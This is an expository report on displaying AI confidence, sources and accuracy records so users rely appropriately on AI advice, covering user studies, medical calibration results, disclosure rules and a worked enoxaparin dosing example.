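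The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but discouraged people from checking elsewhere. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of outside evidence. The bar made people less confident in their own answers but had no clear effect on agreement or checking.

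None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The researchers chose not to recalibrate the AI's confidence, so a better signal might have helped more. Many participants also failed to find the right answer even when they searched for it.

In another experiment, highlighting made people more cautious. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was equally often good and bad. One group saw it unchanged, and the others saw one of three versions:

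- a disclaimer, which reminded users to verify the information
- highlighting, which marked words with a token probability below about 61% in pink and below about 37% in red
- an implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left users to work out the conclusion

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The ratio compares how often people followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart.

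| Version | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow right advice less often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. On the jars, no version significantly improved it, and people took nearly twice as long to deal with implicit answers.

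This is weak support for disclaimers, because testing three versions on two tasks gives roughly a one in four chance of at least one significant result even if none of them work. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the displays they cover. In one of the studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. A disclaimer on every answer also can't help users choose which answers to check.

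Highlighting raised reliance in one of the two experiments and lowered it in the other. Bo and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first, which probably made them more critical of the advice. Neither experiment found that highlighting helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because a low token probability can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

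### Accuracy by type of case

An interface could instead show the assistant's record on similar cases, such as "Children's doses: right in 168 of 200 tests". In the cost comparison, these records did better than the confidence labels because errors were concentrated in doses for children and for adults with kidney failure.

There is some direct evidence that telling people where an AI tends to fail helps them. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, Cabrera and colleagues found that people given these descriptions became better at finding the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately in three different areas. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising but the evidence limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared people's scrutiny of riskier and safer types of content within a single experiment.

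The reliability figure should appear next to the answer it applies to. A user who learns in training that the assistant performs poorly on kidney patients may not remember it months later, when one of 50 requests concerns such a patient. The interface also needs to identify the type of case correctly. If the assistant has no record of a patient's kidney failure, the interface will show the 96% for other adults instead of the correct 60%. The interface should therefore prompt the user for the facts that define each type, or at least display which type it has assumed.

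A developer with only 20 marked answers about kidney patients should show the count and recommend checking.

### Recalibrated confidence

A display such as "Right in 92 of 100 past answers marked like this" shows users the result of recalibration. Producing it requires at least a few hundred graded answers with their confidence ratings, but no access to the model's internals.

With many different ratings, there may be too few past answers for each one. A common solution, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

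ln(c′ / (1 − c′)) = w × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b

Here c is the raw confidence and c′ is the corrected value. The developer chooses w and b to fit the marked answers. For the dosing assistant, w = 0.96 and b = −0.39 turn 95% into 92% and 80% into 72%.

The wording also matters, because "92 of 100" could describe 100 past answers or 900. "828 of 900 (92%)" gives users both the rate and the amount of evidence. With 828 right answers out of 900, the assistant's 95% interval runs from 90% to 94%. With a penalty of 15 for an error, the threshold of 93.3% lies just inside that interval, so checking is probably the better choice.

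Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a similar display. They asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half saw how many times out of 10 the model was correct about similar people. The researchers had confirmed that the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

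Participants who could see the model's confidence used it sensibly, but their final predictions were no more accurate than those of participants who couldn't see it. When the model's confidence was above 80%, they chose its prediction more often than the other group did. Participants who couldn't see the confidence chose the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and AI errors. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so the display rarely changed the outcome. When its confidence was low, the case was usually hard for people too, and their predictions were no better than the model's. Overall, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%.

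This is an important limit on what confidence can do, but participants in the experiment could choose only between their own prediction and the model's. They couldn't check another source, which is the option that matters most in high-stakes work. A pharmacist who sees a doubtful dose can look it up, so a warning can help even if the pharmacist's first guess is no better than the AI's. The experiment was also small, with nine people in each of its eight groups.

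In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), however, people who saw the AI's uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw only its prediction, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Together, the results suggest that good confidence information can help, but that developers can't assume it will without testing it on the users' own task.

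Developers can also put corrected confidence into words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and correct this value with Platt scaling. They then look up hedges that match the corrected value and have another model rewrite the answer with them. In tests on five open-weight models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kind of question used to fit the correction. However, language models rather than people judged how confident each phrase sounded. Since readers interpret hedges differently, a number is safer when a decision depends on a threshold.

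### Sources to check

Sources help differently from confidence, by making it easier to check whether the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight difficult questions with a fictional AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
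|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. No display of confidence clearly did both in the experiments by Bo and colleagues or by Villavicencio and colleagues.

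However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Links can also reassure people who don't read them. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. The sources in the study were real and relevant, and a system that cites pages that don't support its answer could do harm instead. An interface would probably do better to show the supporting sentence itself, such as the line of a dosing guide that gives the maximum dose for a child's weight.

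Explanations were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83% of those that had consistent ones. Only three explanations were inconsistent, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues propose that interfaces highlight inconsistencies. For example, an interface could show a pharmacist that repeated runs gave both 5 mg and 50 mg, which is much more informative than "60% agreement".

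The content of an explanation also matters. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific evidence from the quiz question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%. Cohen and colleagues found that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate on visual puzzles.

When errors are very costly, making checks easier can save more than any improvement in confidence. Suppose showing the relevant line of the dosing guide reduces the cost of a check from 1 to 0.2. Checking all 1,000 answers then costs 200, whereas the best display in the first table cost 520 even when an error cost only 10. But this saving disappears if the quick check misses too many errors. If it misses 10 of the 100 errors and each missed error costs 100, the total is 1,200, compared with 1,000 for checking every answer in full.

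### Withholding the answer or sending it to a person

The system can also withhold a doubtful answer and leave the decision to a person, but this helps only if the person can do better without the answer. Suppose the assistant withholds its 100 "80% sure" answers, 28 of which are wrong. If a pharmacist's time on each question costs 1 and an error costs 10, accepting the answers would cost 280, and withholding them is cheaper only if the pharmacist makes fewer than 18 errors on the same questions. That may be hard without a reference to consult, because cases that are difficult for the AI are often difficult for people too, as in the income experiment.

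People also draw conclusions when an AI gives no prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them partly offset the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more conditions that needed treatment than they did without any AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The interface should therefore state that the AI has not assessed the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) argues that evaluations of such systems must measure how the message that passes a case to a person affects that person's accuracy.

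The interface can also hide the AI's answer until the user has given their own. Gor and colleagues cite research in which overreliance fell when people were made to think before deciding. This takes time on every case, so it makes most sense for experts whose independent judgement is worth having.

### Should the display exaggerate?

All these options are based on the assumption that displayed confidence should match measured accuracy. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) challenge this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They argue that people don't use probabilities as a statistician would, so a developer could choose the displayed figure for its effect on people's final answers.

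The researchers first collected data on how people respond to advice in four tasks, such as identifying the period of a painting or detecting sarcasm. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict whether advice would change someone's response, and by how much. They then adjusted the AI's confidence with a formula like Platt scaling's, but chose w and b to improve people's predicted final answers rather than to match the AI's accuracy. With w = 1 and b = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% would appear as 80%.

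In tests with new participants, the exaggerated confidence generally led to more accurate final answers. Among British participants, the gain over unmodified confidence was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for identifying cities. The gain for American and British participants together was statistically significant.

The result is plausible because the advice was much better than people's own judgement. On paintings, it was right about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, so almost anything that made people follow it more would help. The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants. Li and colleagues found the opposite with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its overconfidence led people to follow more bad advice and gain less from the AI. Neither experiment let people check an answer, so neither measured the harm from skipped checks.

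Altering the confidence shown to users also raises a question of honesty. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. If an interface marked a wrong dose "99%" when the developer knew the figure was 90%, a patient harmed by that dose would have good reason to feel deceived.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also name changes in users as a limitation of their method. Confident errors may lead users to discount the display, as they did in the betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues. If so, the developer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect, which would make the next errors look worse.

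If users ignore an AI's good advice, the developer can show the AI's accuracy next to that of unaided users on the same type of case, such as "AI: 90 of 100; people without AI: 64 of 100". This gives people a reason to follow the AI more often without misstating the chance that it is wrong.

### Matching the display to the decision

What the interface should show depends on how serious an error would be, how much the developer knows about the system's accuracy, and whether the user can judge or check an answer. The ranges of seriousness in this table are rough, because the exact limits depend on the measured accuracy of each group of answers.

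| Cost of an error, in checks | Available data | User | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 5 | Few or no marked answers | Anyone | The answer with sources. Keep the AI's hedges, but don't add a percentage. |
| About 5 to 20 | Few or no marked answers | Anyone who can check | Sources and an instruction to check every answer, with no confidence display. |
| About 5 to 20 | Hundreds of marked answers for each confidence level | Expert | Recalibrated confidence with the number of past answers, plus sources. |
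| About 5 to 20 | Hundreds of marked answers for each confidence level | Layperson who can check | An instruction to check or not, based on measured accuracy and a stated cost of error, plus sources. |
| About 5 to 50 | Hundreds of marked answers for each type of case | Expert who may know facts the AI lacks | Accuracy for the type of case, and the facts the AI has assumed. Add recalibrated confidence if it separates right answers from wrong ones within that type. |
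| 100 or more | Too few cases to show that errors are rare enough | Expert | The relevant passage from a trusted source and a required check. Consider asking for the expert's own answer first. |
| 100 or more | Too few cases to show that errors are rare enough | Layperson who can't check | No answer to act on. Send the case to a qualified person and state that the AI has not assessed it. |

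## Medicine: how the signals perform and what must be disclosed

In medicine, the harm from an error can far outweigh the effort of checking the AI's answer, and the reader may be a specialist, a trainee or a patient. Whether readers should see the AI's confidence depends first on how well it predicts whether answers to medical questions are correct. Results for recent models range from excellent to useless.

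### Medical exam questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models, all now out of date, on 655 licensing exam questions, each in three wordings. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time. Its confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong, a gap of only 5.4 percentage points. The researchers call this the largest gap of any model, but their table gives Llama-3-70B a gap of 5.9.

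In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They drew 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in a separate request.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
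|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, some of this difference is probably due to chance. If any of it is real, a correction fitted to all specialties together would leave the models overconfident on social and preventive medicine.

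*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether the ratings pick out wrong answers, using 500 questions from the same collection. It counts wrong answers given with high confidence, meaning about 80% or more. GPT-4o got 21.6% of the questions wrong, including 18.0% that it got wrong with high confidence, so about five in six of its errors came with high confidence. GPT-5 got 17.2% wrong, including 3.4% with high confidence, or about one error in five. Checking only GPT-5's less confident answers would therefore have caught about 80% of its errors. How much work that takes depends on how many right answers also had low confidence.

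GPT-5 answered 83% of these questions correctly, compared with 91% in the test by Boie and colleagues. Measured accuracy can depend a good deal on the sample and the prompt, even when the questions come from the same collection.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings that clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence hardly changed, which the researchers regard as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information, and accuracy stayed about the same, so the models had little reason to become less confident.

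In their other test, they replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, but its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.60. The wording may have made the models less likely to choose the new option, because many questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, even though it was no longer listed. Even so, a model can be well calibrated on ordinary exam questions and badly overconfident when none of the options is right.

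### Scans, reports and photographs

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about their radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and once without. Another AI model graded the answers, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades. The grading model found clinically significant errors in 146 answers. In 129 of these (88.4%), the answering model had stated a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

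This figure is less striking than it sounds, because the models rated nearly all their answers 8 or higher. The published error rates imply that GPT-4o mini and Grok did so for about 99% of their answers, and Claude for about 97%. The few low ratings were informative. Claude rated roughly 140 of its 4,000 answers below 8, and these included 10 of its 26 most serious errors. A low rating from Claude was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but users also had reason to check the answers it rated 8 or higher, which included the other 16. GPT-4o mini rated only 7 of its 113 most serious errors below 8.

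Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared verbal confidence, answer agreement and a combination of the two. They used 94 multiple-choice quiz cases with ultrasound images, and each model answered every case 20 times. The combined score for a diagnosis is

score = share of runs that chose it × average confidence in those runs

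If 15 of the 20 runs choose the same diagnosis with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.75 × 80% = 60%. The diagnosis with the highest score becomes the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | Accuracy of first answer | Confidence in first answer | Answer agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
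| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined score did best for three of the four models, but 94 cases are too few to establish such small differences. For Gemini, the combined score's 95% interval runs from 0.73 to 0.92, which includes the 0.79 for agreement alone. The clearest result is that Gemini's stated confidence in a single answer was almost useless, while agreement between its answers was a fairly good guide. A hospital would have to pay for 20 runs per case to measure that agreement.

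A newer model did much better with a single answer. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 a photograph and clinical details for each of 200 patients, all of whom had one of four blistering diseases that affect the mouth. The models chose a disease and labelled their confidence low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high (80% or more).

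| Confidence | Claude: right / answers | Gemini: right / answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| Moderate | 92 / 94 | 52 / 72 |
| High | 88 / 88 | 120 / 128 |

By these counts, the labels had an AUROC of 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. A doctor who checked only Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 errors. Yet Claude had the worse ECE, at 0.25 compared with 0.08 for Gemini, probably because it was far too cautious. Its "moderate" answers were right 98% of the time. A developer who chose the model with the better ECE would have picked Gemini, even though its confidence labels were much less useful for finding errors.

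Claude's result may not carry over to ordinary practice. The models only had to choose between four diseases, and in 12 of its 16 errors Claude confused the same two similar ones. Its low ratings may largely have reflected the difficulty of telling those two apart.

Results on other tasks were much poorer. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, which tested AI models on heart tracings, Gemini's confidence averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. ChatGPT's averages were 75.1% and 72.7%. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system with patients in a primary care clinic. The system became more confident as conversations went on, but neither its confidence nor the spread of its possible diagnoses was associated with diagnostic accuracy.

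### Specialists and trainees

Clinicians often see an AI's sources, which can strongly affect their decisions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

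The citations were a useful signal. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But citations also made wrong answers more convincing. The next table compares these physicians with dermatologists in an online experiment, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

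| Group | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, all decisions | 64% | 65% |
| – physician saw a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |
| – physician saw none | 34% | 92% |
| Dermatologists in the online experiment | 10% | 86% |

The 35% comes from only 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign supporting citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because they already found the answer convincing. The difference is large, though. A clinician who reads the sources, as experts usually advise, can still accept a wrong answer.

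The dermatologists in the online experiment, by contrast, rarely followed wrong advice but also ignored nearly all the correct advice that could have fixed their mistakes. Being a specialist therefore doesn't reliably lead to either overreliance or underreliance.

Experience seems to matter within a single experiment. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), trainees changed 75.4% of their decisions about eye disease when the AI's top prediction disagreed with them, while experts changed 42.6%. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice about ear infections, and the least experienced doctors were the next most likely. These two groups were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They seem to have had trouble judging the advice,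 and telling them to trust the AI more or less would not fix that.

Few experiments have directly tested how displayed accuracy or confidence affects clinicians' decisions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes one on diagnosing strep throat by telehealth. Clinicians' average trust was 4.65 with an interface that showed the AI's performance and 4.95 with a familiar clinical score. Because clinicians already knew the score, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing accuracy. The AI was always right, so the experiment couldn't test whether the performance figures helped clinicians reject bad advice.

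*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that the rate at which clinicians overrode the AI fell to 1.7% for predictions with 90–99% confidence, and presents this as a success. But fewer overrides are an improvement only if the AI is right in those cases. A hospital that measured only override rates could mistake growing overreliance for better use of the system.

AI support can also make clinicians more confident without making them reliably more accurate. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the AI's support, but their confidence didn't track whether its suggestion was right.

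### Patients and other lay users

Lay people have less medical knowledge with which to judge an answer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), participants made a diagnosis and then heard an AI's recommendation. They became more confident when the AI agreed with them, even if they were wrong, and often changed their diagnosis when it disagreed, even if they had been right. Whether the AI sounded human or machine-like made no detectable difference.

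The researchers recommend that such systems express confidence in line with their reliability and prompt users to consider other diagnoses, but they did not test either remedy. Hedges helped in the earlier experiment with yes-or-no medical questions, but those participants could search the internet. A patient who can't check an answer needs to know whom to ask instead.

### What developers must disclose

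The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed disclosure rules, but those for medical devices don't apply yet. AI software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess, which makes it "high-risk" under the Act. Its developer will then have three relevant duties:

- Article 13 requires instructions for use that give the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
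- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. It specifically mentions the risk of relying on the output automatically.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and requires the developer to declare that level and how it was measured in the instructions.

The EU postponed these duties on 27 July 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that this includes medical devices, whose previous deadline was August 2027. Until then, EU medical device law still requires instructions that describe a device's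 performance.

The duties themselves could also change. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows limits on Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends that developers describe a device's inputs, outputs, performance and limitations, and suggests a short summary called a model card. Such guidance isn't binding, even in final form. Software for health professionals can be exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition makes sources and reasons important, but it doesn't require a confidence figure.

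Since January 2025, a separate US rule has required developers who supply predictive tools with certified health record software to provide 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its intended use and measures of its performance. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement, so a hospital that wants the information should ask for it in the contract.

None of these rules requires a developer to show confidence for each answer, which is reasonable because a compulsory "95% sure" would do harm where the AI's ratings are as uninformative as some of those above. The bigger weakness is that the accuracy figures may never reach the person making the decision. Article 13 addresses the "deployer", which is usually the hospital, and the US health record rule requires access only for "a limited set of identified users". A purchasing team can therefore receive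 a complete report while the pharmacist on duty sees none of it. Article 14 concerns the clinician more directly, but a hospital could try to meet it through training instead of a reminder beside each answer.

An ordinary chatbot generally isn't a medical device if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, so these device rules don't require anyone to tell patients how often its medical answers are right.

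### A dosing question from start to finish

Suppose an 82-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg has a blood clot in her leg. Her doctor plans to treat it with enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, and a hospital pharmacist asks the dosing assistant from the earlier examples for the dose. The assistant recommends 60 mg every 12 hours, the usual dose of 1 mg per kilogram.

The patient's kidneys work poorly, and they clear the drug from the blood. Her blood creatinine is 1.8 mg/dL. A standard formula for women estimates kidney function, in millilitres per minute, as

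(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 / (72 × creatinine) = 58 × 60 × 0.85 / (72 × 1.8) = 23

Below 30, the US label recommends 1 mg per kilogram once a day. The right dose is therefore 60 mg once a day. The assistant has recommended twice that, which could cause serious bleeding.

The developer could offer the pharmacist these signals:

| Signal | Result for this question |
|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | "95% sure" |
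| Token probability | Not available from this model |
| Answer agreement | 9 of 10 runs say every 12 hours |
| Accuracy on all patients | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Accuracy on adults with kidney failure | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Only the last row gives a clear warning. Recalibrating the confidence over all patients would lower it from 95% to 92%, still far too high for this patient. Han and colleagues' proposed score would be about 86%. Repeated runs would help only if the interface showed the pharmacist that one had produced "once a day".

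Suppose that a wrong dose of this drug is as bad as 200 checks. The pharmacist should then accept an answer unchecked only if it is at least 99.5% likely to be right. For this patient, accepting the answer has an expected cost of 0.4 × 200 = 80 checks. Even for adults without kidney failure, where the assistant is right 96% of the time, the cost would be 8 checks. The pharmacist should check the dose in both cases, so the interface doesn't need to show a confidence percentage. It should make the check quick and hard to get wrong:

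1. The interface takes the patient's age, weight and latest creatinine from her record and shows them with the estimated kidney function of 23. If a value is missing, it states that the assistant has not assessed the dose.
2. The pharmacist enters a dose and how often to give it before seeing the assistant's answer.
3. The interface shows both answers next to the label's dosing table, with the row for kidney function below 30 highlighted.
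4. It adds "Right in 60 of 100 tests on adults with kidney failure. Check this dose against the label."
5. The pharmacist compares the answers with the highlighted row and approves 60 mg once a day.

In the third step, the software should choose the row from the patient's kidney function, not from the assistant's answer. The label recommends 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours for most patients, so an assistant looking for a supporting citation could quote a genuine line that is wrong for this patient. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues suggests that even specialists might accept that citation.

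The interface also must show when it hasn't checked something. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians may treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. They offer no data of their own, but the earlier experiment with withheld predictions is consistent with their argument. If the interface showed a kidney warning only when it had a recent creatinine result, a pharmacist could easily take the lack of a warning to mean the patient's kidneys were healthy.

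The pharmacist's judgement still matters because the formula assumes that creatinine is stable. If the patient's level has risen sharply since yesterday, her kidneys may be working even less well than estimated, and the pharmacist should call the doctor before approving either dose.

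## Testing the interface with users and after model updates

The dosing interface in the last example depends on guesses about how pharmacists will behave. They might type a careless first answer just to see the assistant's, or stop reading the highlighted row after a month. To find out, the developer has to watch pharmacists use the interface on cases with known answers.

### Setting up the test

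The developer randomly assigns users to different displays and gives everyone the same cases. Each user answers a case, sees the AI's answer and any signal the display includes, and then gives a final answer. Users can consult a reference, as they could at work, and the software records whether they do. Comparing a user's answers before and after the AI's advice shows whether they followed the AI or already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 recorded both answers. But answering first probably makes people more critical, so if the real interface will show the AI's answer straight away, some users should test it that way.

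One group should see the AI's answers with no signal, since otherwise the developer can't tell whether the signal helped. The developer should also compare the results with the AI's accuracy alone, the users' own first answers, and the effort of checking every answer.

The test needs many wrong AI answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a user who sees 20 random cases will meet about two errors. Suppose users accept 40% of wrong answers with one display and 30% with another. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 350 decisions on wrong answers for each display, and more if each user makes several, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The developer therefore has to add errors that resemble the system's real ones, in simulated cases that can't affect a patient.

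### What to count

The basic measures are how often users accept right answers unchecked, how often they accept wrong ones unchecked, how often they check, how accurate their final answers are, and the burden of the checks and remaining errors. The next table applies these measures to two invented displays for the dosing assistant, with 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. In this example, a check always finds the right answer, and one error is as bad as 10 checks.

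| Measure | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted unchecked | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchecked | 40% | 80% |
| All answers accepted unchecked | 76% | 89% |
| Checks | 240 | 110 |
| Final accuracy | 96% | 92% |
| Total cost, in checks | 640 | 910 |

Users agree with the AI more often with display B, and they would probably say they trust it more. Their final answers are also more accurate than the AI's alone, at 92% against 90%. A developer who looked only at these results would choose B, even though it doubles the number of missed errors. If a missed error were as bad as having to do 100 checks, the combined burden of errors and checks would equal 4,240 checks with A and 8,110 with B. Both are far worse than checking every answer, which would take 1,000 checks.

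Results from a test with many planted errors need adjusting before they are applied to ordinary use. Suppose display C makes users so wary that they accept only 50% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. In a test where half of 1,000 answers are wrong, the total loss is 1,650 with C and 2,400 with A. At the assistant's real accuracy of 90%, the loss is 730 with C and only 640 with A. The developer should therefore measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, then weight the two rates by the proportions of right and wrong answers that users will meet.

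None of the common measures in the review counts users' checks or the time or effort they take. Of the 22 experiments reviewed, 16 reported final accuracy, 13 overreliance and 8 underreliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched after seeing its answer, but neither figure shows whether they were right to do so. Ten used *relative AI reliance*, which is the share of cases where the user ended up right, out of those where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. Nine used *relative self-reliance*, which is the share of cases where the user stayed right, out of those where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. Twenty experiments also collected ratings such as trust or confidence, but according to the review, these are a poor guide to whether reliance is appropriate.

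The same behaviour can produce different overreliance figures, depending on the definition used. If a user and the AI independently give the same wrong dose and the user keeps it, the traditional definition counts this as overreliance. The two relative measures exclude it because the AI didn't change the user's answer. Anyone comparing two studies should check which cases each one counted. Nearly all the experiments used laypeople or crowd workers, and most looked at single interactions, so they can't replace a test with the system's own users over several weeks.

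### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues distinguish the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. These losses need different remedies. To see how to measure them, suppose pharmacists and the dosing assistant disagree on 100 cases, and in each case either the pharmacist or the assistant is right.

| Patients | Disagreements | AI right | Pharmacist right | Pharmacist followed the AI |
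|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal kidneys | 60 | 48 | 12 | 50 |
| Kidney failure | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Within each type of patient, the pharmacists followed right and wrong answers equally often, so they ended up right in 62 cases. The method compares this result, B, with three others:

- R₀ is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or never following it. Always following it gives 58 right answers.
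- R is the result for an ideal user, who follows the AI for normal kidneys and ignores it for kidney failure. That gives 48 + 30 = 78.
- Rₘ is the result for an ideal user who has to follow the AI as often as the real pharmacists did, which was 70 times. This user follows it in all 60 cases with normal kidneys and 10 with kidney failure, and gets 73 right.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀) = 5/20 = 0.25

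discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀) = 11/20 = 0.55

Most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Because 25 of the pharmacists' 38 errors came from following wrong advice, a developer might add a warning to make them follow the AI less. But if the warning cut their reliance from 70% to the ideal 60%, equally for both types of patient, they would get only about 59 cases right, fewer than before. Showing the assistant's record on kidney failure would help much more.

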